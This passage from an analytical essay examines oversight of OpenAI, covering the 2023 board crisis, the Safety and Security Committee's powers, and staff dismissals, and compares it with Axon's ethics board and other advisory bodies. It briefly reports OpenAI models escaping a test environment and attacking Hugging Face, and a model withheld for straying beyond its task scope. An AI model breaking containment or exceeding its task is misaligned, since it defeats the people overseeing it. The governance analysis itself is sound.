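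WilmerHale's findings carry some weight because its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. However, the committee that hired the firm consisted of Taylor and Summers, both of whom Altman had proposed as directors, and OpenAI published only a summary. The summary partly supports the old board, confirming that its public statement accurately gave its reasons, but criticises the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Taylor told reporters that the review found that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), but that phrase does not appear in the published summary.

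The summary also states that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not show that the dismissal was unjustified, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without having a duty to do so.

Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board then acted quickly, in a process he called "rushed". He blamed the haste on the board's inexperience, and at the trial he added that it had received poor legal advice.

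### Powerless, or badly led?

These events support two readings. One is that the board never had real power over Altman, and any directors who dismissed him would have lost. If so, the reversal reveals much more about the directors' office than about the four people who held it, and replacing them with more capable people would not have helped. The other is that the board had real power and used it badly, in which case a better-prepared board might win with the same legal rights.

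Fortune (2023) took something like the first view when Altman returned, concluding that the money seemed to have won. The case for that view also rests on information. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure, which she had believed could resist pressure from investors, depended on executives keeping the board informed. The directors thus had the right to decide while the executives had the information, which is the problem Aghion and Tirole describe. The board's largest investor could also rebuild the company elsewhere within days.

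Most of the evidence for the second reading comes from the conduct of Murati and Sutskever. They were two of the most senior people in the company and had supplied the case against Altman, but both were publicly on his side by Monday. Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction. If the directors had checked the evidence, agreed a public explanation with these two and taken it to Microsoft on Friday morning, employees might have divided, and a divided staff could not have threatened a mass resignation.

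The University of Virginia offers a partial test, because its board lost a similar fight in 2012 when nobody had a share sale to protect or a rival employer to join. The state's governor appoints the board's members, and Helen Dragas, a property developer, headed it. In the weeks before June 2012, she spoke to each member separately about removing the university's president, Teresa Sullivan. Only one disagreed outright, according to *College and University Governance* (2013), the report of an inquiry by the American Association of University Professors. The board never met to discuss the removal, and it ignored the procedure for evaluating the president that it had adopted seven months earlier. On 8 June, Dragas and her deputy, Mark Kington, told Sullivan that they had the votes, and she agreed to resign. Two days later, the board's executive committee accepted her resignation with three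 members present, one more than it needed.

Dragas spoke of an "existential threat" to the university and the need for bold leadership. She later faulted Sullivan for having no long-range plan, although when the university appointed Sullivan, it told her not to write one. The professors' association had backed the faculty's protest before it began its inquiry, so its harsh verdict on Dragas calls for some caution. But Dragas herself said the board had done "the right thing, the wrong way".

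The faculty senate passed a vote of no confidence in the board, and about 2,000 people rallied outside one of its meetings. Some donors withdrew support or threatened to. The provost, who was the chief academic officer, told a packed hall that he was no longer sure he wanted to help lead the university. The board named an interim president in the early hours of 19 June, but three days later he suspended talks about taking the job. The governor then told the board that he would ask every member to resign if they didn't settle the matter, but he didn't tell them how to settle it.

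*Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Full Board of Visitors* (Harris, 2012) record that all 15 members present on 26 June, including Dragas, voted to reinstate Sullivan. Heywood Fralin, who had seen no grounds for the removal, apologised for not finding out whether three members would call a special meeting about it, as any three had the right to do.

Virginia's case shows that a board can be forced to back down even when employees hold no shares and no company like Microsoft is involved. Both boards announced a decision without warning to people whose cooperation they needed, gave reasons too vague to defend, and chose a successor who did not stand by them. These similarities partly support the second reading. But Virginia's board, unlike OpenAI's, also answered to a governor who could threaten all its members at once, and we don't know whether a careful board would have won in either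 case.

OpenAI's board also gave way sooner than Virginia's. Virginia's reversed itself 16 days after announcing Sullivan's resignation, while OpenAI's took five days, even though nobody had the formal power to dismiss it. The share sale and Microsoft's offer probably explain much of the difference, because they left the OpenAI directors very little time to repair a bad start, for example by publishing evidence or letting Shear's investigator begin work. The most plausible conclusion is that the board had real power but little room for mistakes. It might have removed a chief executive whose staff were divided, but we can't tell from the evidence whether any amount of preparation would have divided a staff with so much to gain from Altman's return.

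### What the Virginia board kept

The University of Virginia's board kept its power to remove a president but made it harder to use. In November 2012 it began requiring a two-thirds vote at a meeting of the full board, and it raised the executive committee's quorum from two members to three. It also introduced quarterly evaluations of the president and gave faculty representatives non-voting places on its committees. That December, the regional accreditor, which certifies that universities meet its standards, still put the university on warning for a year. It wanted evidence that a minority of members could not control the board.

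The two-thirds rule alone might not have kept Sullivan in her job in June 2012, since nearly every member had gone along with Dragas. The requirement to meet might have mattered more, because members who had deferred to Dragas in private would have had to hear one another's doubts. These rules would make a future removal more difficult, but critics would have less reason to call it the work of two people.

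Most of the members also kept their seats. Kington resigned during the crisis, but the governor reappointed Dragas, and the state legislature confirmed her in January 2013 by 29 votes to 9 in one chamber and 63 to 33 in the other. Sullivan remained president until 2018. OpenAI's board also kept its right to dismiss the chief executive and later gained further powers through new committees and legal terms, but of the four directors who had used that right, only D'Angelo remained.

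## What replaced the defeated board: oversight at OpenAI since 2024

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024 alongside three new directors. Axios' *AI's destiny* predicted that nobody would be able to challenge his leadership again, and that the new board was unlikely to block a strategy the old directors had lost their seats for questioning. No later board is publicly known to have tried to dismiss him. It is harder to tell whether anyone has blocked his plans, because OpenAI has since given the power to stop unsafe releases to a committee that works in private.

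The first version of that committee had little independence. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee was therefore supposed to advise on Altman's decisions, although he sat on it and several other members worked for him. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) noted that OpenAI created the committee after the two scientists responsible for long-term risks, including Sutskever, resigned.

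When Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves, new directors Taylor and Summers also defended Altman there and pointed to the new committee, Business Insider reported. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and noted that three safety-focused directors had lost their seats in 2023.

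In September 2024, after a 90-day review, the board reorganized the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as independent and listed no employees, including Altman, among its members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI addressed safety concerns, although it held this authority "along with the full board".

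### The terms of October 2025

A few months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that could have left the committee, which belonged to the nonprofit's board, with nothing to oversee. Under the December 2024 plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, the nonprofit would be entirely separate and would focus on philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

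OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such organisations, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. That October, both officials agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

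California's version, a signed memorandum, confirms that the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. When the for-profit's own directors decide such matters, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That rule should make it harder for investors to argue that directors who accept a costly halt had a duty to protect revenue.

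The terms on independence apply mainly to the committee's chair. He must sit on the nonprofit's board and "will not be a director on the PBC Board", the board of the for-profit. He may attend all of the for-profit board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this should raise the probability that the principal is informed. One more nonprofit director must stay off the for-profit's board, but that director need not belong to the committee. The committee's other three members could therefore serve on both boards.

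Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI's nonprofit must give "advance notice to the Attorney General of any material changes to the SSC's authority", referring to the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, but it requires at least 21 days for some larger changes, such as a change in who controls the for-profit or the loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint its directors. California can hire experts to examine these larger changes at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice gives officials time to prepare an objection, but the memorandum does not give California a veto.

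Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Their main addition was protection for those powers. The committee's authority had come from a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, which the board could presumably have rewritten by itself. The memorandum ends only if California and OpenAI both consent in writing, so OpenAI can no longer release itself from the promise.

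### Who could act in 2023 and who can act now

The new arrangement keeps the old board's broad power and adds a narrower one.

| Question | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board, with four votes out of six | The for-profit's board, whose directors the nonprofit's board can replace |
| Who can stop a release? | The nonprofit's board, which had no separate safety committee | The Safety and Security Committee, as well as the boards |
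| Who can change these rules? | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, but it must notify the state of major changes and cannot end the memorandum alone |
| Who outside can enforce them? | The attorneys general, using their general powers over charities | The attorneys general, with specific commitments to enforce and, in California, an agreed court |

The memorandum does not mention dismissing the chief executive. A company's board ordinarily does this, so the nonprofit's directors would have to act through the for-profit's board and replace its members if they refused. This extra step may matter little while many of the same people sit on both boards. The greater obstacle is that employees could again threaten to leave and another company could offer to hire them, which defeated the board in 2023 and which nothing in the memorandum prevents.

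Halting a release should be easier to carry out than dismissing a leader. Staff have to hold back one product rather than work for someone they may not want. Investors might lose some weeks of revenue, but they keep the leader they invested in. The committee also does not need to find a successor who will stand by it. The narrower power may therefore give its holders more real authority than the old board had, at least over releases.

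However, some dangers arise before any release. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A right to halt releases could not have stopped that. The committee's approval right also covers safety practices during development and might allow it to order a stop to training or testing, but the memorandum explicitly gives it only the power to halt releases.

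The terms also protect the committee's authority better than they protect its members. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but gives him no fixed term, and it does not restrict the nonprofit board's ability to replace any committee member. The board could argue that replacing members requires no notice because it does not change the committee's authority. A halt could then remain in force while the members who ordered it lost their seats, as most of the directors who dismissed Altman did. The nonprofit's control also lasts only while it holds a special class of shares. Its board may decide to give those shares up, although that would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice.

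Outside enforcement depends on the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The memorandum applies only to its parties, so employees and members of the public probably could not rely on it in court. Under it, disputes between California and OpenAI go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But an attorney general first has to learn that something is wrong. Senior managers of the for-profit must be available to meet the California attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum does not require the safety committee to tell the state when it orders a halt, or when someone overrules it.

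A dispute in February 2026 showed that enforcers and other outsiders can compare a release with written criteria much more easily than they can show that a committee with wide discretion should have ordered a halt. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken California's 2025 law on frontier developers by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Part of the dispute was about how well the model could work by itself over long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, compared the release with OpenAI's written criteria and replied that they did not look ambiguous to him.

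### Whether the committee has ever refused

There is no public record of the committee refusing a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He said that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the memorandum's "require", but one word from an interview is limited evidence about the committee's powers.

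Observers disagreed about what to expect from the restructuring. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The old board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but it failed, which supports his doubt. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but thought the commitments might prove to be "words on paper".

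Two decisions in September 2026 fell within the committee's powers. One was to release GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did on 3 September. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and setting safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The committee therefore either accepted the safeguards or failed to stop the release.

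On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Both reports present this as the company's decision. The committee may have refused the release in private, or executives may have withdrawn the model because they expected a refusal. In the second case the committee's power affected the decision without being used, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions predicts. Executives may also have decided without considering the committee, in which case we can't infer anything about the committee's power from the decision.

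Executives know whether the committee has ever refused them, so confidentiality need not weaken its power over them. But it does make outside support less likely, because employees and attorneys general can't support a halt they never hear about. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee often wins in private or always agrees with executives. If it ordered a halt and then backed down, secrecy would protect its reputation with everyone but the executives.

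The appointment of Paul Christiano is better evidence that OpenAI's board did not want a compliant overseer. Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 per cent risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted developers to slow down where necessary.

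The board probably would not have chosen Christiano if it wanted someone who would approve every release. But his announcement came six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and he is only one member of the committee. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot judge the committee this way while it keeps its decisions confidential.

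### Pressure on the people who inform the committee

The committee relies on briefings from company leaders before major releases and on regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. Its members, including Kolter and D'Angelo, also have other jobs, so like Aghion and Tirole's thesis examiner they probably have little time to find problems themselves. The committee is therefore weaker if safety staff lose access to information or become afraid to pass it on.

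In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a memo about OpenAI's weak security with board members, and that the company told him this memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. If his account is right, informing the board contributed to his dismissal.

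Changes to OpenAI's safety teams have also raised doubts about the information that reaches the committee. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that the company merged its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and that its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Glaese thus became responsible for both research progress and the staff who may have to warn against releasing the results of that research.

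In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

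The two accounts agree that senior people in separate areas handle the different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. Jain could still compile that overview for the committee, but the committee would then depend heavily on one executive, who has her own superiors.

The most serious dispute began on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls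 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

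On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information to the press about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest models. They wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on this problem with board members and senior executives, and had understood that senior people supported it. They also mentioned rumours about a "shared board-level memo", an allegation they said OpenAI had never put to them.

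The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also asked it to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see.

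OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety warnings (CNA, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026). The committee itself does not appear to have answered in public, though it may have done so privately.

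The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. The company has not shown that the violations it alleges took place, and the researchers are defending their own conduct. Even if OpenAI was enforcing genuine rules, it may have frightened other staff. The remaining employees' beliefs matter most for the committee. If they can't tell which contacts could cost them their jobs, they will probably avoid doubtful ones, including conversations with auditors and directors. Kolter's right to see whatever the for-profit's board sees does not help if an engineer never writes a concern down. The memorandum gives OpenAI's staff nothing like the protection that Toyota gives workers who pull the cord.

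### A protected power or a compliant overseer?

The evidence supports fairly well the claim that the 2023 defeat led to a narrower but better protected power. The committee can stop a release without finding a new chief executive, and OpenAI can't unilaterally cancel its agreement with California. But the defeat did not produce this protection by itself. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and without that plan the committee's authority might still rest on a board resolution. The old, broader power to remove the people in charge formally survives, but it is probably weaker in practice than it looked before November 2023, because any director considering it now knows how employees and a major investor responded last time.

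The claim that OpenAI got a compliant overseer with a more strongly worded mandate fits the first months of 2024 better than 2026. Altman had proposed most of the new board and at first sat on the committee meant to advise on his company's safety decisions. His removal from that committee and Christiano's arrival count against the claim. The lack of any known refusal is only weak evidence for it, because a strong committee that works in private could leave the same public record as a weak one.

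A halt that OpenAI's executives openly resisted would be much better evidence. Its result would again depend partly on the staff, most of whom sided with Altman in 2023. According to Korbak and his co-authors, 394 OpenAI employees have since signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so some might support a committee that wanted to slow a release. But signing a petition is a smaller commitment than siding with the committee against one's employer, and the October dismissals may have made employees less willing to take that risk.

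## Advisers who resign and advisers who are dismissed

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, an advisory body can't order a halt, so its members have to pressure the company to listen by publishing their objections or resigning. Either step can hurt the company, because companies recruit respected outsiders partly for their reputations. Their presence reassures customers, regulators and employees that someone independent has looked at the company's plans, and a public quarrel takes that reassurance away.

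A threat to resign works only if the company believes it. Suppose a project is worth 5 to a company, but the company would lose 8 in reputation if its advisers resigned together. If the company is sure that they would resign, it drops the project. If it puts the chance at one half, the expected loss is only 4, so it goes ahead. The advisers then resign, and the company ends up 3 worse off than if it had listened. But those advisers are now gone and can't threaten to resign over the next project. Their replacements could, and the first resignation might make the threat easier to believe, but the company picks the replacements and can choose people who are less likely to leave.

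Advisers don't use up their power to publicise criticism in the same way, since they can publish one report after another. But they can only criticise plans they know about, and the company decides what to show them.

### Nine resignations at Axon

Axon, called Taser until 2017, sells stun guns and is the largest US producer of body cameras for police. In 2018 it founded an AI Ethics Board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that the members gave guidance and did not approve products. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Members signed agreements that let them discuss a product once Axon had made it public but barred them from discussing any product that never reached production, so the public might never hear about a product they had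 talked Axon out of early.

In return, Axon promised to discuss any product that raised ethical concerns with the board before launching it. The board could advise Axon but could not decide the outcome. On the board's advice, Axon kept face recognition off its cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon rejected the board's advice on other occasions, and the board continued its work.

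In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year on the idea, as Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) recount in *Axon's Project ION*. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so police who face an armed person often use guns instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer and perhaps save that person's life. The board studied only this use, which its members found the most persuasive, and drew up safeguards for a pilot. For example, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before anyone could fire it, and Axon would be able to disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

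In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. Members worried that officers would use more force if they could use it from a distance. The evidence was mixed, but a study of Chicago's police suggested that giving officers Tasers had raised their overall use of force by 10 per cent without reducing their use of guns. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the meeting, said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* that some members didn't trust all of the country's 18,000 police agencies with the product because their quality varied too much.

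On 24 May, before the board had explained its reasons to Axon, a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. The drones would be stationed inside schools and other public places and linked to cameras that streamed live video. The board had never studied this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. Friedman told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board.

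The board first objected publicly, in a statement that called the announcement "deeply regrettable" and that Axon itself tweeted, according to GeekWire. Four days after the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined knowing Axon could refuse their advice, but that Axon had now bypassed its promise to consult them.

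The vote count supports their explanation. Eight members had voted against the pilot, but nine resigned, including the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for it. They could accept losing an argument about drones, but if Axon could skip the board whenever it was in a hurry, their names would reassure the public about plans the board had never seen.

Smith paused the project at about the same time. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he called it unfortunate that some members had "chosen to withdraw", so he knew about the resignations when he defended the decision. He was also under pressure from objections on social media. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was among the nine who resigned, also thanked the people who had objected there. We can't tell whether the resignations or the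 social media objections alone would have been enough to make him pause the project.

The pause probably did Axon little harm. Friedman pointed out that the company couldn't have had anything ready for a couple of years, and Smith described the school drone as "an idea, not a product" in a statement that Police Magazine printed. He returned to the subject seven months later, when he announced partnerships with drone companies at an Axon conference in January 2023. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could startle people with a noise as loud as a rifle.

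Axon had no Taser drone for sale when The Markup asked in September 2023. A spokesperson said that interest was greatest where a drone could save the lives of officers and the public, which sounds closer to the use the board had studied than to Smith's plan for schools. The resignations may have helped make schools a lower priority. But Axon still wanted to arm drones, and the technology was so far from ready that it is hard to credit anyone with delaying it.

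### The board that Axon chose next

The old board disbanded soon after the resignations. On 1 September 2022, Axon (2022) announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own vice presidents, Regina Holloway. Axon calls the council independent. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year.

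That task is narrower than the old board's, at least as written. The old board's public rules covered any new AI application with substantial ethical risks. An outside group, the Policing Project at New York University, ran its meetings and helped write its reports. The Markup found in 2023 that the new council's operating principles and reports were not on Axon's website. The old board's reports were also gone, and its web address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drones. Axon has since offered a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

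The replacement council may still give good advice. Axon's *Rethinking vision* (2026) credits it with helping to define the limits on a system that detects events in live video, such as a fall or a fight. One limit is that staff must review higher-impact alerts. But this is Axon's own description of advice it accepted. Outsiders would learn more about the council's independence from a case where it opposed something Smith badly wanted.

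The former members kept one source of influence, which was speaking publicly. Once Smith had announced the drones, the members' confidentiality agreements no longer stopped them from discussing what he had disclosed, and in January 2023 they published their reasons and all their proposed safeguards. Like the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, they could speak more freely after leaving but no longer saw their former company's plans.

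### Six years without face recognition

The board's best-known success came much earlier, in June 2019. It advised Axon not to develop products that match faces against a database, including for body cameras, because the technology was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. Smith accepted the advice in limited terms. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes a statement that Axon would not sell such products for its cameras "at this time".

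On 2 December 2025 Smith announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the 2019 decision a pause and wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout. The advice therefore kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for almost six and a half years, but did not stop the company from preparing to add it.

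Up to 50 officers wore the cameras in the trial, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), and used them for face recognition only in daylight. The software compared the faces they recorded with watch lists of 7,065 people, most of whom the police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape. The officers did not learn of any matches, because trained colleagues reviewed them later at the station. These details come partly from the Associated Press's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

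The old board had set conditions for reconsidering face recognition. The technology would have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board also wanted evidence of real benefits, and it thought no place should adopt face recognition without an open and democratic process. The Edmonton trial met these conditions only in part.

Smith wrote that the technology had become much more accurate. But Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce its accuracy, especially for darker-skinned people. Friedman asked the company to publish its tests. He objected that Axon and the police had started a trial without enough transparency or public debate, though he did not oppose holding one.

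The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the city's police, had reviewed the plan in September and raised no objections. But Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement, and her office said that the police did not have its approval. The police replied that the rules required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for an answer (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*).

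Axon did not clearly break its promise, because Smith had limited it to "at this time" and circumstances had since changed. But he had not said who would decide when they had changed enough. In 2019 the board expected to take the question up again once the technology met its conditions, but by 2025 it no longer existed. The resignations over drones had removed the people best placed to judge whether Axon had met the conditions for face recognition. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the replacement council, but he did not say whether the council had recommended the trial.

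The trial has not yet led to a product. A fault stopped the facial matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the test into January. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the commission's chair expected the police to report on the results before taking any further action.

### Why other advisory bodies came to an end

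At Axon, the advisers resigned. When a company or government closes an advisory body, critics often suspect that the closure is punishment for unwelcome advice. Three facts can help test that suspicion: what the body had done beforehand, how soon afterwards it was closed, and what else ended at the same time.

In 2016 DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, invited nine public figures to review its work with British hospitals. They published annual reports, and the second, in June 2018, pressed the company to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Five months later Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended. Google said the panel suited a British project and not a global one, which is plausible, since the team did move. But the reorganisation strengthened the tie the reviewers had asked about and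 removed them when their question mattered most, even if nobody intended to punish them.

Google's external AI council never gave any advice. The company announced its eight members on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google cancelled the council on 4 April. The case suggests that an advisory body needs the trust of staff before it can lend credibility to anyone. It doesn't show how a company treats advisers who oppose it, because the council never had the chance to oppose Google.

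Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had advised the company since 2016 and grown to about 100 organisations and experts. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December three council members resigned in public, warning that users were becoming less safe. Musk responded by accusing the council of failing to act against child exploitation. Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting. Musk was replacing or dismantling much of the company at the time, so the council might not have lasted anyway. But the resignations and his angry response make punishment a more plausible motive here than at DeepMind.

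The Department of Homeland Security set up the US Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks and recommend improvements. In April 2024 the board published a report on an intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office.

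The evidence connecting those two events is weak. More than nine months and an election separated them, and the department used the same order to dismiss the members of its other advisory committees. A change of government explains the dismissals better than a wish to protect Microsoft. Although the order was not aimed at any particular inquiry, it interrupted the board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies and spared those companies a public report.

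For each body, the table shows the answers to the four questions about what survives a contested use. Axon appears twice because its two decisions had very different outcomes.

| Advisory body and what it had done | Did the written power survive? | Did the overseers keep their seats? | Did anyone use the power again? | Did the overseen party comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's board, after advising against face recognition in 2019 | Yes, until 2022 | Largely, until 2022 | Yes, on licence plate readers and drones | Yes, until the trial of December 2025 |
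| Axon's board, after opposing the drone pilot in 2022 | No; a council with a narrower task replaced it | No; nine resigned and the board disbanded | Only informally, when former members published their report | Briefly; Axon paused and then returned to the idea |
| DeepMind Health's panel, after two annual reports | No | No | No | Unclear; the team joined Google |
| Google's external council, before giving any advice | No | No | Nobody ever used it | There was no advice to follow |
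| Twitter's council, after six years of advice and three resignations | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, after its report on Microsoft | Yes, on paper | No | It began another inquiry, which the dismissals interrupted | Largely; Microsoft accepted the findings |

None of the four dissolutions was clearly punishment for using a power, but advisers are still at risk, because a company that dislikes them can quietly show them fewer plans or let their terms run out without closing the body. People invited to join a new advisory body may also care less about why the last advisers were dismissed than about how easily it happened. All of these bodies depended on the company or department that created them, and none had the kind of entrenchment that OpenAI's committee gained from its agreement with California.

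### Staff, customers and the law

A defender of advisory bodies could reply that this account overlooks their influence outside the company. Advisers who resign may lose the argument internally but persuade people who have more power over the company.

Employees are the most promising audience. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, these employees had an advantage over advisers because the company needed their labour. But Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, after a little under seven years, about as long as Axon's decision on face recognition lasted.

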